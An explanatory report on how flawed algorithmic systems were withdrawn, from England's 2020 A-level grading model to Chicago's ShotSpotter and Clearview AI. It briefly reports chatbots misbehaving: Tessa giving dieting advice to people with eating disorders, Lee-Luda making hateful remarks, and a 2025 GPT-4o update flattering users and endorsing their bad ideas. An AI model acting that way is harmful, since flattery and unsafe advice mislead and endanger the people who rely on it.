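Houston's teachers needed more than three years and a lawsuit to get rid of their secret ratings. In August 2020 the British government dropped the formula that had set A-level grades across England, four days after students received their results. An American charity, a Korean start-up and a Californian hospital have withdrawn systems about as quickly. When these four organisations backed down, none of their critics had won in court, and few had more evidence than screenshots or their own results.

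### How England replaced its exams

Most university applicants in England take A-levels at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail, and many universities make offers that depend on particular grades. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The government still wanted students to receive grades, distributed much as in other years, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find a way to do this without exams.

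Ofqual asked teachers to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved, and to rank the students in each subject. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), found the teachers' grades implausibly high. They would have given an A* to 13.9% of entries, up from 7.7% in 2019. Teachers told Ofqual they had mostly predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so Ofqual could sensibly argue for adjusting the grades, because accepting them would have penalised students with stricter teachers.

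For most classes the model discarded the teachers' grades and kept only their rankings. It first predicted what share of a school's students should get each grade or better in a subject:

P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade, p is the share that national patterns would have predicted for those students from their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and q is the same prediction for the 2020 students. The value of r is lower when Ofqual had GCSE records for fewer of the students. If the 2020 students had similar GCSE results to the earlier ones, the school received its old results again. The exam boards then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking and adjusted the grade boundaries so that each subject's national results were close to those predicted.

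Suppose 60 students took biology at a school over the previous three years and 20 take it in 2020, with similar GCSE results. Before the national adjustment, the model would grade them like this:

| Grade | Previous 60 students | Share | 2020 students, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* or A | 0 | 0% | none |
| B | 6 | 10% | 1 and 2 |
| C | 24 | 40% | 3 to 10 |
| D | 18 | 30% | 11 to 16 |
| E | 9 | 15% | 17 to 19 |
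| U | 3 | 5% | 20 |

Maya ranks first and her teacher expects an A*, but she gets a B because nobody at the school has recently done better. The student ranked last fails, even if the teacher expected a pass.

Outstanding GCSEs would have helped Maya somewhat. In Ofqual's sample figures, a student in the top tenth for GCSE results has a 78.6% chance of an A or better and a 36.1% chance of an A*. For a student near the middle, the chances are 6.7% and 0.5%. If the 2020 group matches earlier ones except that Maya replaces a middling student, the predicted share rises by (78.6 − 6.7)/20, or 3.6 percentage points, for A or better, and by 1.8 points for A*. The model places the top student of 20 at the 2.5% mark, so she now gets an A but still not an A*. A student who did poorly at 16 but improved afterwards would get no such help. The model also made no allowance for a school's improving results,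 because Ofqual decided that following such trends risked unfairness.

### Why small classes did better

A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will do, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean, a type of average, of the number of students in 2020 and the total in the earlier years. If the mean was below 5, Ofqual used only the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the model, and in between it combined the two. A class of 5 with 15 earlier students has a harmonic mean of 1/(0.5/5 + 0.5/15), or 7.5, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 75%.

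Teachers graded generously, which favoured students in classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades. In Latin, where 72% of schools had such classes, the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In psychology, where classes were large, it was 0.2 points above. Ofqual had foreseen this problem. It could have offset the higher grades in small classes by marking larger classes down further, but judged that this would be worse for students in the larger classes.

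The model and the boards lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 280,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, and Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. That was little comfort to a student whose university place depended on that grade. The share of entries with an A or A* rose everywhere, but by different amounts:

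| | 2019 | 2020 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 |

Critics took the 4.7-point gain as proof that the algorithm favoured private schools. But private schools and comprehensives both improved on their 2019 results by about a tenth, so the figures are stronger evidence that colleges lost out. Colleges tend to teach large classes, so they benefited little from the rule for small ones.

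Ofqual found no evidence that the process introduced bias against any social group. When it tested the model on 2019 results, excluding classes of fewer than ten students, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. But the test assumed teachers had ranked their students correctly, which nobody could check in 2020. A model can also match national results closely and still give Maya the wrong grade.

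### Four days in August

Scotland had already had the same dispute. On 4 August its exam authority published results after lowering about 125,000 teacher estimates, roughly a quarter of the total. For Highers, the exams most Scottish universities rely on, the adjustment cut the pass rate by 15.2 percentage points among students from the poorest areas and by 6.9 points among those from the richest. Students protested in Glasgow, and on 11 August the Scottish government restored every lowered grade.

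English ministers had two days to respond before England's results came out. They kept the model and promised that students could appeal if they had done better in a mock exam. On results day, 13 August, students who had lost university places spoke to reporters, and crowds gathered outside government buildings in London over the following days. Foxglove, a group that brings legal challenges over technology, backed a student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, who threatened to take Ofqual to court. They argued that Ofqual had the power to grade students on their own attainment but not on their schools' records, and that the grading broke data-protection law. The Good Law Project, another campaigning legal group, prepared a separate case. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for the mock-exam appeals and withdrew them within hours.

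On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, before a court had heard either case. The appeals guidance in Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), updated six days earlier, was already out of date. Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). GCSE results were due three days later, so waiting would have meant giving younger students millions more grades by the same method.

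The alternative was ready because schools had submitted teachers' grades in June. Using them was easy, but it brought back the generous grading that Ofqual had tried to remove. At least 37.7% of A-level entries received an A or A*, compared with 25.2% a year earlier.

### Tessa, May 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had run a helpline since 1999. In March 2023 it told the helpline's staff, who had recently formed a union, that the service would close. Fortune (2023) reported that a chatbot called Tessa was due to replace them on 1 June, though the charity later said that closing the helpline and using the chatbot were separate decisions.

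On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot. Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she needed. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. When Maxwell described this on Instagram, the charity's vice-president for communications called it "a flat out lie" in a comment, then deleted the comment after asking for screenshots, according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and got similar advice. The charity took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the screenshots.

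Seven months earlier, in October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, had sent the charity screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), that wording was quickly removed, but the chatbot stayed in use. Johnson and colleagues found that owners were much less likely to abandon a system when they settled complaints in private. Tessa's case fits that finding, though Maxwell's screenshots were also more alarming than Ostroff's.

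The researchers who built Tessa had given it only prewritten answers. Cass, the company that operated it, added a feature that composed new ones. Cass said the contract allowed this, while the charity said it had not been told about the change. A lawsuit over that dispute could have taken years, but the charity could switch the chatbot off without resolving it, and Cass had been providing the service free. Switching off the chatbot did not bring the helpline back, so callers lost both.

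### Lee-Luda, January 2021

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee-Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Lee-Luda played a 20-year-old woman and attracted more than 750,000 users. It made hateful remarks about sexual minorities, and some men steered it into sexual conversations. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reported that the company suspended it on 11 January, less than three weeks after the launch.

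People also wanted to know what data Lee-Luda had been trained on. Scatter Lab had used messages that couples uploaded to its earlier app, Science of Love, which estimated affection from chats. Users said they had never agreed to this. That Friday the company promised to discard the data and the trained model once official investigations ended, and said it would build a new chatbot from scratch, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

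The complaint about the data took much longer to settle than the one about what the chatbot said. Anyone could read its hateful replies, but regulators and lawyers had to prove what had gone into the model. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company, Scatter Lab, 103.3 million won. In June 2025 a Seoul court found that the company had used the data of about 600,000 people without meaningful consent, and awarded plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each (about $290), according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company appealed, according to Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

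### Stanford's vaccine formula, December 2020

Stanford's hospitals expected 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine in the first delivery and used a formula to decide which staff to vaccinate first. PBS reported that the formula was a set of hand-written rules that scored each employee from 0 to 3.48 based on age, job and public health guidance. Seven of the more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treated many of the Covid-19 patients, made the list. Some senior doctors who were working from home ranked above them.

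Stanford's formula gave higher scores to staff over 65 or under 25, so most residents missed out on those points. Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that a chief resident told colleagues that residents had also lost out because they rotate between wards and had no "location" to enter. The priorities were defensible, because older people were far more likely to die of the disease, but the formula gave too little weight to exposure at work. Managers had also seen that the first 10,000 doses would cover most residents, but had not noticed that the first 5,000 would cover almost none.

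The chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders on 17 December, saying that the leaders had known of the mistake since Tuesday. More than 200 residents and fellows protested the next morning, and the hospital apologised that day (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020). By Monday night more than 600 residents and fellows had received a vaccine. A doctor quoted in the Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) said that managers replaced the algorithm by emailing department heads to ask who was at highest risk.

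### What the quick cases have in common

In all four cases people could see the harm at once and show it to others. A student could compare the teacher's grade with the official one, and Maxwell could post a screenshot. Critics of COMPAS, by contrast, needed an audit of thousands of records to find a pattern.

Each system also had one organisation that could end it alone. Responsibility for the A-level grades was the most divided, between ministers, Ofqual and the exam boards, but a single announcement was enough to withdraw them. By contrast, people who object to Workday's software face thousands of employers as well as the vendor.

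The affected people could also act together. England's students got their results on the same morning, and Stanford's residents worked in the same hospital, which was asking them that week to volunteer for intensive care. In Arkansas, by contrast, nurses and software reassessed disabled people one at a time in their own homes. The chatbots' users were strangers, but they could compare replies on social media.

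Finally, the owners could easily stop using the systems. England could fall back on teachers' grades and Stanford on its department heads, while the owners of the two chatbots could do without them. Pi and colleagues also list tangible harm, coalitions and available alternatives among the factors that shape such disputes.

A case from 2025 fits most of this pattern. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Users posted examples over the weekend, and on 28 April the company began to restore the previous version. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that trial users had liked it. The harm was visible, the company controlled the model, and the old version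 was available. But nobody organised a campaign, and OpenAI repaired the product rather than withdrawing it. Organised pressure may matter less when an owner can easily undo a change and its customers are complaining.

Quick cases alone cannot show which feature matters most, because slow campaigns may have had the same features. Robodebt had most of them by early 2017. People with false debts were telling their stories together on #NotMyDebt, and one government ran the scheme. But the government had no cheap way to replace it. Checking each person's payslips took staff time, and the scheme was supposed to save money. The government kept averaging incomes for almost three more years.

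## How do councils, legislatures and regulators end a system?

Chicago switched off its gunshot detectors in September 2024 without a replacement, though the lack of one had helped to keep Robodebt going. The mayor only had to let a contract run out. Governments can also ban a type of system by law or order a company to stop using one, and a constitutional court can strike down the law that permits a system. Campaigners need the least proof to get a contract refused, but that decision is also the easiest to undo.

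### Chicago's microphones

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and street lights to detect gunfire. Software picks out sounds that might be shots and locates them using small differences in when each sound reached the microphones. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then reviews the recording, and if it seems to be gunfire, the police send officers (Topper and Ferrazares, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, 2024). SoundThinking has also bought assets of the company behind PredPol. Chicago put ShotSpotter into 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with those that had the most gun violence. An alert had the same priority as a 911 call about a threat to life.

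Supporters wanted the system because people often don't call 911 when they hear shots. A study of Washington, DC, and Oakland by Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac found that only 12% of gunfire led to a 911 call. They counted gunfire using ShotSpotter's own detections, so if some of these were fireworks or backfiring cars, the true share is higher.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) reports that officers found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of 50,176 alerts, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because someone can fire a gun and leave no casing, victim or witness. SoundThinking claimed 97% accuracy, but Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody had independently tested this. The low figure matters to a city even if every alert was a real shot,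 because officers were spending about 75 hours a day on these calls and usually finding nothing they could use.

The report also gave campaigners evidence that police stopped and frisked people more often in areas where they believed alerts were common, according to South Side Weekly. The city later agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that officers used alerts as a pretext for such stops, and $500,000 to a man whom prosecutors had charged with murder based on an alert.

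### An election promise

In March 2021 an officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot and killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. The campaign against the system began that summer, organisers told Truthout. The Stop ShotSpotter Coalition directed its demands at the mayor, who could end the contract without a vote. Brandon Johnson promised to end it when he ran for mayor, The Trace (2024) reports, and he won in April 2023.

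The City of Chicago (2024) announced on 13 February 2024 that it would not renew its ShotSpotter contract, which was due to expire three days later, but would keep the system on until 22 September. In These Times' *Brandon Johnson Drops ShotSpotter* reports that the organisers welcomed the decision but called it imperfect because they had wanted the microphones off in February. Alyx Goodwin, an early member of the campaign, was by then a policy adviser in the mayor's office.

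Eric Piza, a criminologist who had led a federally funded evaluation of the system, presented his results to city officials about two weeks before the announcement. In *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* (Piza, 2024), he says he does not know how much they influenced the decision. They can't have been the original reason for it, since Johnson had made his promise the year before, but they probably made the promise easier to keep.

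The council voted 34–14 to endorse an effort to overturn the decision to shut down the system, as Cherone reports in *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort*. The police superintendent, Larry Snelling, also wanted to keep it, and council members tried to let him sign a contract with SoundThinking himself. He did not openly defy the mayor, who had appointed him and could dismiss him. The alerts stopped in September, as planned.

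### What the studies found

Piza's team compared the parts of Chicago that had ShotSpotter with similar areas that did not. Officers responding to alerts stopped closer to the gunfire than officers responding to 911 calls, and police recovered more illegal guns where they had the system. But there were no fewer shootings, and police did not solve more of them. The results in Kansas City were similar, except that police there also received fewer calls about shots.

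The evidence on how much sooner officers arrived is less clear. Chicago police figures, based on times that officers logged, showed them reaching alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls. South Side Weekly reports that a study using patrol cars' GPS records found a difference of only about ten seconds. GPS is the better measure, since officers often fail to log their arrival. Neither comparison covers shootings that nobody reported, where the system could have helped most.

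Topper and Ferrazares looked instead at police calls unrelated to gunfire. Districts received ShotSpotter at different times, which let the researchers compare the change in a district that had just got it with the change in districts that had not. The published version (2026) finds that dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to these calls, officers arrived 13% later and an arrest was 9% less likely. In the 2024 draft, the delays were about one minute for dispatch and two for arrival, and they were longer on days with fewer officers on duty, as one would expect if alerts were using up officers' time. The arrival figure is less reliable than the dispatch figure because about 45% of arrival times were missing from the records.

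If alerts slowed the police down, response times should have improved once the alerts stopped. Robert Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, tested this in the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, using the most urgent 911 calls that did not involve gunshots. His two comparisons show how many minutes faster police became:

| Periods compared | Beats that had ShotSpotter | Other beats | Difference |
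|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Supporters of the shutdown cited the 4.2 minutes. SoundThinking objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that about half of this was a citywide improvement and that the comparison was between a summer and a winter. Both points are right, though the difference shrinks but does not disappear when the seasons are accounted for, as in the table's second row. The company also objected that the beats with ShotSpotter had much more crime than the others and so were a poor match. That remains a problem, and Vargas told a council committee that he had not meant to establish "definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). Still, his estimate of one to two minutes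 is close to the delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the system was introduced, using different years and methods, so ShotSpotter probably did slow the response to other emergencies.

The fall in killings is much weaker evidence about the system. Homicides dropped by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that had had ShotSpotter, but WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract* puts the citywide fall in 2025 at 29%. Jens Ludwig and Katie Hill argued in February 2026 that nobody knows the causes of the decline but that they are probably national, according to UChicago Harris (2026). The shutdown did not bring the wave of violence that its opponents had predicted, but there is no good reason to think it prevented any violence.

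The best evidence for keeping ShotSpotter concerns whether people who have been shot survive. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which Ludwig directs, compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without the system. About 17% of all shooting victims died, and the rate was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with ShotSpotter. Applied to the 2,124 shootings in the covered districts in 2023, that is about 85 lives a year. The researchers put the chance that the effect was real at roughly three in four, well short of the usual 95% standard. They published the estimate in a newspaper article. A mayor might reasonably take a three-in-four chance of saving 85 people a year seriously. But the city never used alerts to send paramedics, so any benefit would have to come from police reaching victims sooner. A follow-up study could check whether victims in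 those districts have become more likely to die since the shutdown, compared with victims just across the boundary.

### The search for a replacement

When Johnson shut the system down, he promised to find a replacement. A working group of officials and activists had discussed the alternatives and recommended keeping ShotSpotter, according to South Side Weekly, which obtained the group's notes. In February 2025 the city asked for bids for a system that would cover all of Chicago and report gunfire within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) doubts that any product can do this. Nine companies bid, including SoundThinking. In June 2026 the chief procurement officer said she did not expect a final contract until February 2027, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter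 replacement could take*.

In a non-binding referendum on 3 November 2026, just over 72% of voters supported bringing gunshot detection back, Hecke (2026) reports in *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*. Hecke's site, CWB Chicago, has been critical of the shutdown, but other news outlets reported the same result. Peter Chico, a councillor and former police officer whose ward had the microphones, says his constituents ask him every day when the system will return. He asks its critics, "What about when there are no calls?" That is a fair question, and response times to 911 calls don't cover gunfire that nobody reports.

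In October the city announced a pilot in six districts that used to have ShotSpotter. It has since changed the plan, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. On 18 November the council gave the procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). Chicago will elect a mayor on 23 February 2027. The campaign has kept the microphones off for more than two years, but it won by persuading one mayor, and the next mayor could sign a contract within weeks of taking office.

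### Licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars. Software reads the licence plates, stores the time and place, and alerts officers when a plate is on a watch list. Police value the cameras for finding stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Customers can let other police forces search their records, and most opposition has been about this sharing. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched data from more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

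Austin's council approved a Flock contract in 2023 despite local opposition. Days before a vote on renewing it in June 2025, an audit of the police programme found that officers had failed to document or justify more than 20% of their searches as department policy required. It also found that the contract allowed Flock to keep data for longer than the council's limit and possibly to share it with outside agencies. More than 30 community groups opposed the renewal, and the city let the contract lapse at the end of the month. According to the digital-rights group EFF, whose local ally took part, the campaigners did not think they had enough votes even on the Monday before the scheduled vote.

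Austin's auditors used the search log to check whether officers had followed their own department's rules. Unlike the audits of COMPAS and Epic's sepsis model, this did not require measuring the system's errors, such as how often the cameras misread a plate. In a similar case, an Illinois state audit found that Flock data had gone illegally to federal immigration authorities, and the city of Evanston used that finding to end its contract for 19 cameras.

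Opponents of a system have an advantage when its contract is about to expire, because supporters then need a majority to keep it, whereas opponents need a majority to pass a ban. In San Marcos, Texas, the council split 3–3 and the Flock contract lapsed. Houston's school board had also lost its teacher-rating software through a tied vote. Vendors can weaken this advantage by offering free trials, which let a police force start using a product without a purchase that the council would have to approve. When the council later votes on paying for the product, it is deciding whether to take away something that officers already use.

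EFF counts at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. The count is slightly high because it includes Denver, where the mayor extended the contract after the council unanimously rejected an extension. In Chicago, by contrast, the mayor ended a system that the council wanted, so campaigners need to know who has the power to sign contracts.

The reasons officials give also affect how long a refusal lasts. In Hays County, Texas, Commissioner Michelle Cohen said her vote to end the contract was "more about the company's practices versus the technology", according to EFF. An official with that view could accept cameras from a different company. Austin's police still had plate readers from another vendor, Axon, after the Flock contract ended. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the council paused its cameras in October 2025, and the city cancelled the contract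 after Flock installed two more without the city's knowledge.

### Los Angeles pauses

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against LASER and PredPol, used much the same methods against Flock. It attended the police commission's weekly meetings and, on 6 May 2026, sued to obtain the department's agreements with the company. According to Knock LA's *LAPD Suspends Contract with Flock Safety For Now*, the lawsuit revealed a July 2023 contract due to expire in July 2026. On 11 July the police announced they were suspending it.

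The department's chief information officer said the department acted out of concern over who owned the data, while the coalition said it acted because people had organised. Both explanations could be true. In April a police commander had told the commission that the department would not sign a new $1 contract that did not establish its ownership of the data, so the city was already bargaining over this point. But the coalition had been raising data-sharing with federal immigration agencies at the commission's meetings for some time.

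The police were still talking to Flock after the suspension, so they had not yet abandoned the system. If the two sides agree on better terms, the result will be a repair, which the coalition says it never asked for. One of its organisers, Grace Zhang, said the police wanted "a cleaner contract, a quieter contract". Stricter terms would address data sharing with outside agencies but would do less about officers who misuse their own access, such as the Riverside County deputy who used plate data to track down and abduct a former partner and received a six-year sentence in 2026.

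### Banning face recognition

A ban covers every vendor, regardless of contract dates. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. San Francisco was the first American city to do so, and Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed within weeks. Supporters cited the error rates reported in *Gender Shades* and the danger that police could track anyone who walked past a camera. Police groups replied that officers would lose a quick way to identify suspects from video.

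These laws were fairly easy to pass because few of the departments relied on the technology at the time, but they were harder to write. San Francisco soon had to amend its ordinance because the city had issued staff with iPhones, which unlock by recognising the owner's face. The ban also did not cover other police forces. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. In Austin, which had restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received results from at least 13 such searches.

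Some lawmakers later relaxed their bans. Virginia in effect barred local police from using face recognition in 2021, then allowed it again in 2022 with accuracy standards and reporting rules. New Orleans banned it in December 2020. In July 2022, when murders were rising and the force was short of officers, the council let police use it to investigate violent crimes. Politico reported in 2023 that of 15 completed searches, nine had found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that New Orleans police had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras, although the 2022 rules allowed only searches for particular suspects.

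Fifteen searches are too few to judge the technology, and the live alerts did lead to arrests. But the case shows how a partial ban can fail. Under the earlier rule, a journalist or defence lawyer could check compliance by asking whether police used the software at all. The council replaced it with a rule that depended on why and how police used the software. Police then went beyond what the new rule allowed for about two years before the public found out.

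### Europe forbids some predictions

The European Union has banned one kind of crime prediction in all its member states. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems whose assessment or prediction of a person's risk of committing a crime is "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble gives examples of these characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

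The word "solely" greatly narrows the ban. Police may still use a system to support a person's judgement of whether somebody took part in a crime, if that judgement already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban also does not normally cover predictions about places, so PredPol's boxes would be legal, but a score built from someone's address, debts and family would not. A list like LASER's is harder to classify because most of its points came from what police could call objective facts, such as arrests, but some came only from contact with officers.

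Fair Trials, which campaigns for the rights of people accused of crimes, and dozens of other organisations had asked for a broader ban. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for one that would also have covered predictions based on location or past criminal behaviour. National governments wanted to keep more of these tools, arguing that police need them to direct limited resources, and the final law was a compromise. The Act bans only the crudest person-based tools. It classes the rest as high-risk, which means that their owners and vendors must meet rules on testing, documentation and human oversight. The Act does not apply in Britain, where Amnesty found many police forces using such tools.

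Somebody also has to prove that a given system relies only on profiling. If officers look at each score before acting, the owner can argue that the system does not, even if the officers almost never disagree with the software. The Austrian courts have considered the same question about job-centre advisers.

### A five-year order against Rite Aid

A regulator can act against one company without a new law. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020, mostly in big cities, to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry, from sources such as security cameras and employees' phones. When the software matched a customer to an image, it alerted staff, who might follow the person, order them to leave or call the police. Rite Aid said the purpose was to deter theft and protect its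 staff and customers.

The FTC, the federal agency that received EPIC's complaint about HireVue, accused Rite Aid of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, trained staff properly or kept track of false matches. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for the same image in over 130 shops across the country. False matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one shop, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

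In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to an order that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. Without the deletion requirement, it could have started again with the same database when the ban ended. The company paid no fine and disputed the allegations.

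Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, around the time Reuters published an investigation of it, so the FTC's order did not shut it down. The press seems to have brought about the shutdown, and the FTC's order served mainly to prevent the system's return and to warn other retailers. The order's effect on Rite Aid was short-lived, since the company went bankrupt for the second time in 2025 and closed its remaining shops.

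The FTC argued that Rite Aid had used face recognition unreasonably, but it did not argue that shops may never use it. A retailer with better testing and training could therefore defend itself. A future commission may also choose not to bring such cases.

### A constitutional victory that kept the platform

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 on hessenDATA, a platform that police in the state of Hesse had used since 2017. It runs on software from Palantir, which also supplied the LAPD, and lets officers search many police databases at once and see links between people, addresses, phone numbers and cases. Hesse's government said the platform saved investigators a lot of time and had helped them against terrorism and gangs that blow up cash machines.

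The Society for Civil Rights, a German group known as GFF, organised the constitutional complaint with journalists, lawyers and activists. They did not have to show that the police had searched for them or that the software had made mistakes. They argued that the state's police law allowed such searches too broadly and violated each person's right to control the use of their personal data.

The court agreed. It reasoned that combining data is a separate intrusion, even if the police collected each item lawfully, because the combination can reveal new things about a person and come close to a full profile. The more data the police use and the more complex the analysis, the stronger the justification they need. The court found Hesse's law unconstitutional because it let the police analyse data to prevent serious crimes before any sufficiently specific danger had emerged, and put hardly any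 limits on the kinds of data or the methods.

The court did not order the police to switch off the platform, however. It immediately voided the provision in Hamburg, which had passed a similar law but did not yet use such software. In Hesse, where police used the platform thousands of times a year, the court let the law stay in force with restrictions until the end of September 2023 so that the state could write a better one. The state parliament amended the law that summer, and the police kept using hessenDATA.

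This outcome arose because the complainants had challenged the law, and the court had said that a sufficiently precise law could justify such analysis. The judgment still changed what police in Hesse may do, because the new law ties searches to particular dangers and offences. The judgment also set standards for every other German state. GFF has since brought further complaints, including one in July 2025 against Bavaria, whose police also use Palantir's software.

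## How do owners resist, and what overcomes it?

Owners usually defend a system before they concede anything, as Hesse's government did with hessenDATA before it rewrote the law. Pi and colleagues sorted the owners' reactions in their 43 cases into six kinds and suggested how campaigners could counter them.

| Owner's response | Cases | What it costs challengers | Suggested countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
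| Denying responsibility | 15 | They must work out whom to pursue | Trace early who designed, bought and used the system |
| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | They must prove what the owner could have checked | Collect reports of harm from many people |
| Restricting who may challenge | 9 | They spend time and money arguing over whether a court can hear them | Share tools and templates, and bring joint cases |
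| Justifying the system | 20 | They end up debating accuracy on the owner's terms | Argue about notice, reasons and appeals |
| Keeping it secret | 16 | They lack the evidence to test it | Argue about notice, reasons and appeals |
| Conceding a little or delaying | 5 | They remain subject to the system, sometimes after winning | Plan a separate campaign to get the change carried out |

Pi and colleagues often recorded several responses for one case, but their counts are probably still too low. For example, they say that Arkansas's human services department made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while keeping its formula, and argued that people should finish the department's appeals process before going to court. Yet they coded the case under neither delay nor restriction. They present the countermeasures as lessons from the cases and did not compare campaigns that used them with similar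 campaigns that did not.

Some denials of responsibility fail more easily than others. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about a discounted fare, and the airline refused him the discount. It told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but in 2024 the tribunal ordered it to compensate him. Derek Mobley needed about 17 months to overcome Workday's argument that it only supplies software, partly because Workday's customers do decide whom to hire.

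### Clearview and the New York police

The eating-disorder charity that denied Tessa had given bad advice dropped its denial within a day, after Sharon Maxwell sent screenshots. A denial by the New York police about Clearview AI took much longer to disprove. Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells searches of them, mainly to police. An officer uploads a picture and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. noyb, an Austrian digital-rights group, says the company claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

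After the New York Times revealed Clearview's methods in January 2020, a police spokesperson said, "There is no institutional relationship between the NYPD and Clearview." In February, BuzzFeed News reported from leaked company records that New York officers had run more than 11,000 searches. Emails that the department released in 2021 under the state's records law showed that it had been trying the product since 2018. The spokesperson may have said "institutional" to leave room for free trials and accounts that officers opened themselves. Critics needed a leak and a records request to establish that officers had used Clearview, although the department could have found this out by asking its detectives.

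The department later barred its officers from using Clearview. According to Pi and colleagues, a fire marshal got around the ban in June 2024 by running a search for the police to identify a suspect from a protest at Columbia University. A judge dismissed the resulting case in June 2025, and the Legal Aid Society sued to find out how often this had happened. San Francisco police officers had evaded their city's ban in a similar way.

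### Fines that nobody can collect

After privacy commissioners in Canada began investigating Clearview, the company left the country in July 2020 and suspended its contract with the federal police. European regulators have had far less success. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and France later added €5.2 million because it had not complied. A Dutch fine of €30.5 million, reported in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024), brought the total to €95.7 million. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid none of the fines.

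European data-protection law applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, but fines against them can be hard to collect. Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty requires American courts to enforce European administrative fines. Greece's consulate in New York tried to deliver the Greek regulator's decision, but nobody from the company came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had never expected to get the money and had chosen the maximum fine to shame the company.

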